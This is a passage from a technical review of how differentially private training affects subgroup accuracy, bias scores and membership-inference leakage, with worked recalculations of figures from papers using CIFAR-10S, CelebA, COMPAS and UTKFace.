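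In Suleymanov and colleagues' main tables, private random forests reduced the attacks' success to within two points of guessing for nearly all subgroups of the real datasets, but accuracy changed very unevenly. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race, accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points for people whose true label was unfavourable and fell by 30 to 37 points for those whose true label was favourable. This pattern held for both racial groups, so the private model was probably predicting the unfavourable outcome for many more people. The paper instead describes the groups that lost most as "privileged" in one place and as often underrepresented in another.

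Evidence from images comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*. They trained 400 models for each audit, leaving out a random selection of the training examples each time. For each example, they chose the loss threshold that best separated models trained with it from models trained without it. A group's risk is the average attack advantage over its members, and the leakage gap is the difference between the most and least exposed groups. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs, Law is a tabular dataset, and the private models have ε = 10:

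| Method | MNIST, gap | UTKFace, gap | Adult, gap | Law, gap | MNIST, accuracy | UTKFace, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.92 | 1.75 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 95.9% | 85.9% |
| DP-SGD | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 86.8% |
| DP-SGD-S | 2.92 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 92.6% | 84.6% |

DP-SGD narrowed the leakage gap by 28% on MNIST and by about a third on the other datasets. In two simpler attacks, the MNIST gap had appeared to widen slightly. It rose from 2.45 to 2.63 points with one threshold for everyone, and from 1.248 to 1.254 points with one threshold per group, though the second difference is too small to mean anything.

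Some of the increase in risk that Yang and colleagues found with their own audit is probably due to chance, although they take it as a sign that the audit is more sensitive. If they chose each threshold on the same 400 models that they used to measure success, as their description suggests, even an example that leaked nothing would show an average advantage of about 6 points. This inflation should be similar in all groups, so it should mostly cancel out in the gap between them, but it makes the absolute risks unreliable.

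Yang and colleagues observed that groups with more influence on the weight updates leak more, so their method, DP-SGD-S, lowers the clipping norm for those groups and raises it for the others. This can work against remedies for unequal accuracy, because a rare group with large gradients needs more influence for the model to learn it, but more influence also makes its members easier to detect. They report that DP-SGD-S didn't worsen unequal accuracy in their tests, but didn't fix it either.

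The privacy proof for DP-SGD-S also has a gap. The method adds noise to each group's summed gradient before setting that group's clipping norm, but divides the sum by the exact number of training images in the group. Adding an image changes this number, much as it changes the divisor in the faulty implementations that Wang and colleagues audited. Unless the group sizes are public, the proof doesn't establish the stated ε for the whole method.

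Fairness training without differential privacy can leak membership in a different way. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained face classifiers on data with nine majority images for every minority image, then applied methods that reduce bias. The fairer models resisted standard membership attacks better than the original ones. But an attacker who could query both versions could identify training images better than existing attacks could, because the bias correction changed predictions for training images differently from predictions for other images.

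## Do the accuracy techniques increase subgroup bias?

Hassanpour and colleagues found that bias rose with accuracy as they added the techniques, both with and without differential privacy. Their main evidence comes from CIFAR-10S, where colour correlates with class. The final private network clearly relies on colour, but how much the techniques contributed to this is less certain, because the baseline networks' scores are surprisingly low.

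### The bias score

The score comes from Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, the paper that introduced CIFAR-10S. For each class c, let Colᶜ be the number of colour test images that the network assigns to the class and Grᶜ the number of grey ones. The score for the class is

max(Grᶜ, Colᶜ) / (Grᶜ + Colᶜ) − 0.5,

and the bias score is the average over all classes. If the network labels 80 grey and 120 colour images as ships, the score for ships is 120/200 − 0.5 = 0.1. The lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 0.5, when every image that the network assigns to a class has the same colouring.

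The score doesn't measure whether predictions are right, so a network that guesses at random would score close to zero, about 0.01 on CIFAR-10S and 0.03 on CIFAR-100S, which has fewer test images per class. These scores are slightly above zero because the formula always takes the larger count, so chance differences can't cancel. Wang and colleagues included the score mainly for comparison with earlier work. Their primary measure was accuracy, averaged over classes and the two colourings.

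### What happened as the techniques were added

Hassanpour and colleagues measured the score at each stage of their ablation, with ε = 8 for the private networks:

| Technique added | CIFAR-10S, private | CIFAR-10S, non-private | CIFAR-100S, private | CIFAR-100S, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Group normalisation | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
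| Tuned batch size | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Weight standardisation | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation multiplicity | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

For CIFAR-100S, the figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The text gives a rise from 0.11 to 0.27 without privacy and from 0.10 to 0.26 with it. The table is probably right, because a second table repeats its final values and the text elsewhere puts the private network 0.06 above the non-private one.

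The paper attributes the rise in the bias score under private training on CIFAR-10S mainly to parameter averaging. Averaging added 0.03 when the techniques were introduced in sequence, but only 0.01 when applied alone to the baseline. The larger batch added 0.01 in sequence and 0.03 alone. Group normalisation and DP-SAT each added 0.02 alone, and weight standardisation and augmentation each added 0.01. These differences are too small to rank the techniques, because scores are rounded to two decimals and no spread between runs is reported. The overall rise is more convincing, because no technique lowered the score in any column or when applied alone.

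### Which images gain accuracy?

Hassanpour and colleagues suggest that the techniques improve predictions mostly for well-represented groups, but their accuracy figures can't show this. The final private network correctly classifies 65.4% of the colour images and 65.2% of the grey ones. Colour is the usual form for five classes and grey is for the other five, so any advantage for the usual form cancels out in both totals.

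The bias score allows a rough estimate of what the totals hide. Suppose every class leans towards its usual colouring by 0.15. The network then assigns 65% of the 10,000 colour test images to the five mostly colour classes, although only half belong there. On balance, 1,500 images have moved out of the mostly grey classes, which contain 5,000 of the images. This makes the error rate for unusual colouring 30 points higher than for usual colouring, provided that all other mistakes are equally common in both groups. The same calculation for the other CIFAR-10S networks gives these estimates:

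| Network | Usual colouring for the class | Unusual colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Private, baseline | 58% | 50% |
| Private, all techniques | 80% | 50% |
| Non-private, baseline | 68% | 66% |
| Non-private, all techniques | 95% | 77% |

If these estimates are roughly right, almost all the gain in private accuracy went to images with the usual colouring. This supports the paper's explanation better than the paper's own evidence does. When models were trained without privacy, accuracy rose for both groups but more for the usual one, so the bias score can rise even when the smaller group's accuracy improves.

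The estimates could be wrong by several points, because networks may confuse classes with the same usual colouring more often in one group than in the other. Accuracy for each class and colouring would settle the question. *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias* (2021) provides part of this information by reporting equality of opportunity, which compares how often a network recognises members of a class in each subgroup, for CIFAR-10S.

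Accuracy can improve without increasing bias. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10S without privacy and got 88.5% accuracy and a bias score of 0.074. When they gave the network a separate final classifier for each colouring and added the two classifiers' scores at test time, accuracy rose to 92.0% and bias fell to 0.004. The method should also work with DP-SGD, since each image's loss depends only on its own label and colouring.

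### Has a weak network simply not learned the shortcut?

The private baseline is only 54% accurate, so its bias score may be low because it has learned little, including about the link between colour and class. In that case, the techniques would raise bias only by helping the network learn. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives some support for this explanation. In its simplified model, short training or strong regularisation leaves bias close to its level in the data, while longer training can raise or lower it.

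Experiments with image classifiers suggest the opposite. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) turned some CIFAR-100 images into negatives, more often in one of two broad classes than in the other. Early in training, the networks were accurate on images that had the usual form for their class and very inaccurate on the rest. Bias was highest at this stage and fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects. Very small networks also amplified bias strongly. When the task was instead to identify negatives, with the object as the misleading cue, early bias was low, so a weak network evidently learns whichever signal is easier.

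Colour is an easy signal for a network to detect. A linear classifier could tell colour images from grey ones with 99% accuracy using the internal features of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10S network, and with 82% accuracy even when the features came from a network trained only on colour images. A weak network trained on CIFAR-10S should therefore rely heavily on colour.

Two results from Hassanpour and colleagues also count against the weak-network explanation. The final private network is about as accurate as the non-private baseline (65% versus 67%), but its bias score is 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the baseline. Bias was also slightly higher at a privacy budget of ε = 1 than at ε = 8, although the stricter privacy at ε = 1 makes the networks less accurate.

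This leaves the low baseline scores unexplained. A score of 0.01 is about what random guessing would give, so the non-private baseline apparently did not use a cue present in 95% of its training images, despite misclassifying a third of its test images. If something in the baseline set-up kept the scores artificially low, the techniques added less bias than the table shows. The final scores are easier to believe. The non-private network's 0.09 at 86% accuracy is close to the 0.074 that Wang and colleagues measured at 88.5%, and the private network's 0.15 is about twice Wang and colleagues' figure.

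A better test would compare networks of equal accuracy. Researchers could stop training the non-private network that uses all the techniques when it reaches 65% accuracy, then measure its bias.

### Gender bias in celebrity portraits

The CelebA experiment uses correlations between attributes and sex that were already in the dataset. Hassanpour and colleagues define bias as women's share of the portraits that the network labels with an attribute, minus their share of the portraits that really have it. If women make up 60% of the people who are smiling but 62.4% of those the network labels as smiling, the bias is 0.024.

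The performance measure was mean average precision, which reflects how well the network ranks portraits with an attribute above those without it. A perfect ranking scores 100. The portraits were weighted so that men and women with an attribute count equally.

| Network | Mean average precision | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private, baseline | 74.3 | 0.011 |
| Non-private, with techniques | 77.8 | 0.019 |
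| Private (ε = 8), baseline | 54.6 | 0.013 |
| Private (ε = 8), with techniques | 66.1 | 0.024 |

The techniques again raised both performance and bias, but the increase in bias was small. In the private network, it was about one extra woman in every 90 portraits labelled with an attribute. The paper does not report how much these figures vary between runs. Its list of settings shows no augmentation multiplicity for CelebA, so this test is not evidence about augmentation.

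The formula also gives a negative score when a network exaggerates the link between being male and an attribute more common in men, such as baldness. Exaggerations in opposite directions would then cancel out in the average over all attributes, unless the researchers reversed the sign for attributes more common in men, which the paper doesn't mention.

Attributes with a skew of at least 80% towards one sex lost 9.0 points of average precision, against 7.4 for the others. These losses are the drop from the non-private baseline to the private network that uses all the techniques, so the difference could come from privacy, the techniques or both. Comparing the private networks with and without the techniques, attribute by attribute, would isolate the techniques' effect.

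Other researchers found less cause for concern about large batches. Berrada and colleagues used very large batches and parameter averaging in their chest X-ray classifiers, which had about the same subgroup gaps as non-private ones. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a pre-trained network privately on CelebA with batches of 1,024. Accuracy for the worst-off group improved as they relaxed ε, and they conclude that large batches can reduce the disparity that earlier studies found with small ones. But they varied ε, not the batch size, and kept the checkpoint that did best for the worst-off group on validation images, which would itself reduce the disparity. They saw no such improvement when they trained from scratch on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background correlates with the type of bird.

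### How augmentation can help one class and harm another

Augmentation can shift accuracy between classes even when neither colour nor sex is involved. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that strong random cropping raised average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by up to 20 points for some classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines whether this also happens with methods that blend images, such as mixup. All of this evidence comes from non-private training.

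Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced much of the harm to confusion between related classes. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel but is still labelled "car". A network trained on such crops learns to classify wheels as cars, so its accuracy on the wheel class falls.

Part of the reported harm came from ambiguous labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but many pictures contain several objects or fit several classes. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, average accuracy fell by 5 points with the original labels but only 1 point when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any plausible label. This change also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points.

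To fix this, they cropped the car images less, because those images caused the confusion. This kind of adjustment raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5 points. Balestriero and colleagues had instead reduced augmentation for the classes that lost accuracy, which didn't help. Under differential privacy, setting the crop strength by class wouldn't change the sensitivity, since each image's crop would depend only on its own label. But choosing which classes to adjust would use some of the privacy budget if it required the private images.

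The flips and four-pixel shifts in private CIFAR-10 training are too mild to crop a car down to a wheel, but they could still strengthen a colour shortcut. All 16 copies of a colour photograph are in colour, so averaging their gradients preserves the components that depend on colour and partly cancels those that depend on details that vary between copies. This might explain the rise of 0.02 when augmentation multiplicity was added to the private sequence, though the rise is too small to show it. Randomly turning some of the copies grey would test this directly.

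The private ablations report only average accuracy, so researchers could also check whether augmentation shifts accuracy between classes in private training. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures such shifts as the gap between the best and worst class accuracies with augmentation minus the gap without it.

### One score for accuracy, leakage and bias

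Hassanpour and colleagues also combine their three measurements in a harmonic score:

HS = 3 / (1/A + 1/P + 1/F),

where A is accuracy, P = 2(1 − AUC) measures resistance to the membership attack and F = 1 − 2 × bias measures fairness. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The harmonic mean is always pulled towards the lowest of the three, so a network can't make up for very poor privacy with high accuracy.

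The paper illustrates this with two examples. It correctly gives three values of 0.5 a score of 0.5. It gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 a score of 0.136, but the formula gives 3 / (10 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.23. The corrected score is still well below 0.5, so the example still supports the paper's point.

The errors in the results matter more. Applying the formula to the paper's own measurements gives:

| Dataset | Training | Score in the paper | Score from the formula |
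|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | Private | 0.525 | 0.523 |
| CIFAR-10S | Non-private | 0.532 | 0.525 |
| CIFAR-100S | Private | 0.618 | 0.467 |
| CIFAR-100S | Non-private | 0.566 | 0.621 |

On CIFAR-100S, the correct scores reverse the ranking. The paper's introduction says that differential privacy lowers the score on this dataset, which the formula supports, but its results section contradicts this by saying that differential privacy improves the balance.

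On CIFAR-10S, the two networks have almost the same score, although the non-private one is 21 points more accurate and the other has a privacy guarantee. The score does not include ε. It also depends heavily on the attack AUC, which on this dataset probably reflects different proportions of colour and grey images among members and non-members. If the AUCs were the same as on ordinary CIFAR-10, the scores would rise to 0.75 for the private network and 0.79 for the non-private one.

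A single score can hide the study's main finding. With the AUC held at 0.82, the private CIFAR-10S network scores 0.524 before the techniques are applied and 0.523 after, even though accuracy rises by almost 12 points and bias nearly quadruples.

The score is calculated from averages, which can hide a badly affected group. Zhang and colleagues trained a non-private network on Waterbirds that reached 81% accuracy on average but only 34% for one group. Leakage also varied by group. At a false-positive rate of about 3%, a likelihood-ratio attack identified 31% of the training images in the most exposed group and 3% in the least exposed. Training designed to raise accuracy for the worst-off group barely changed these rates.

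### Removing the most exposed images

Removing the unusual images that leak most can expose others that had been safe. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. They trained 200,000 networks to find the 5,000 images most exposed to a likelihood-ratio attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of all the training images as members, but only 0.1% of the other 45,000. After they removed the 5,000 and retrained, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000. Removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause.

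Hassanpour and colleagues ran their own three rounds of removals, taking out 5,000 images each time. Accuracy dropped and bias on CIFAR-10S tended to rise, with and without differential privacy, while the attack's AUC hardly fell. They suggest that the removals lowered accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

Another explanation is that the removals changed the mix of colours. Only 2,500 of the 50,000 training images have the unusual colouring for their class, so one round could have removed them all, and colour would then have perfectly predicted which group of five classes an image belonged to. If the attack instead picked images with the usual colouring, three rounds would have reduced the skew slightly, from 95% to about 93%. The paper doesn't report how many images of each kind were removed, so the cause of the rise in bias is unclear.

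The smaller dataset also makes private training harder. Under the total-noise rule, keeping ε = 8 with 35,000 images requires 43% more noise or about half as many steps. Some accuracy would therefore have been lost whichever images were removed, and a control run with random removals would show how much. The stated ε for the last network excludes the privacy loss from training the earlier networks that the researchers used to choose the images.

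The paper reports that removal improved the harmonic score in private training, despite the lower accuracy and higher bias, and may be a way to balance the three goals. The score can rise even when accuracy and bias worsen because privacy is the lowest of its three components on CIFAR-10S. For example, if accuracy fell from 65% to 60%, bias rose from 0.15 to 0.16 and the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.80, the score would rise from 0.52 to 0.53.
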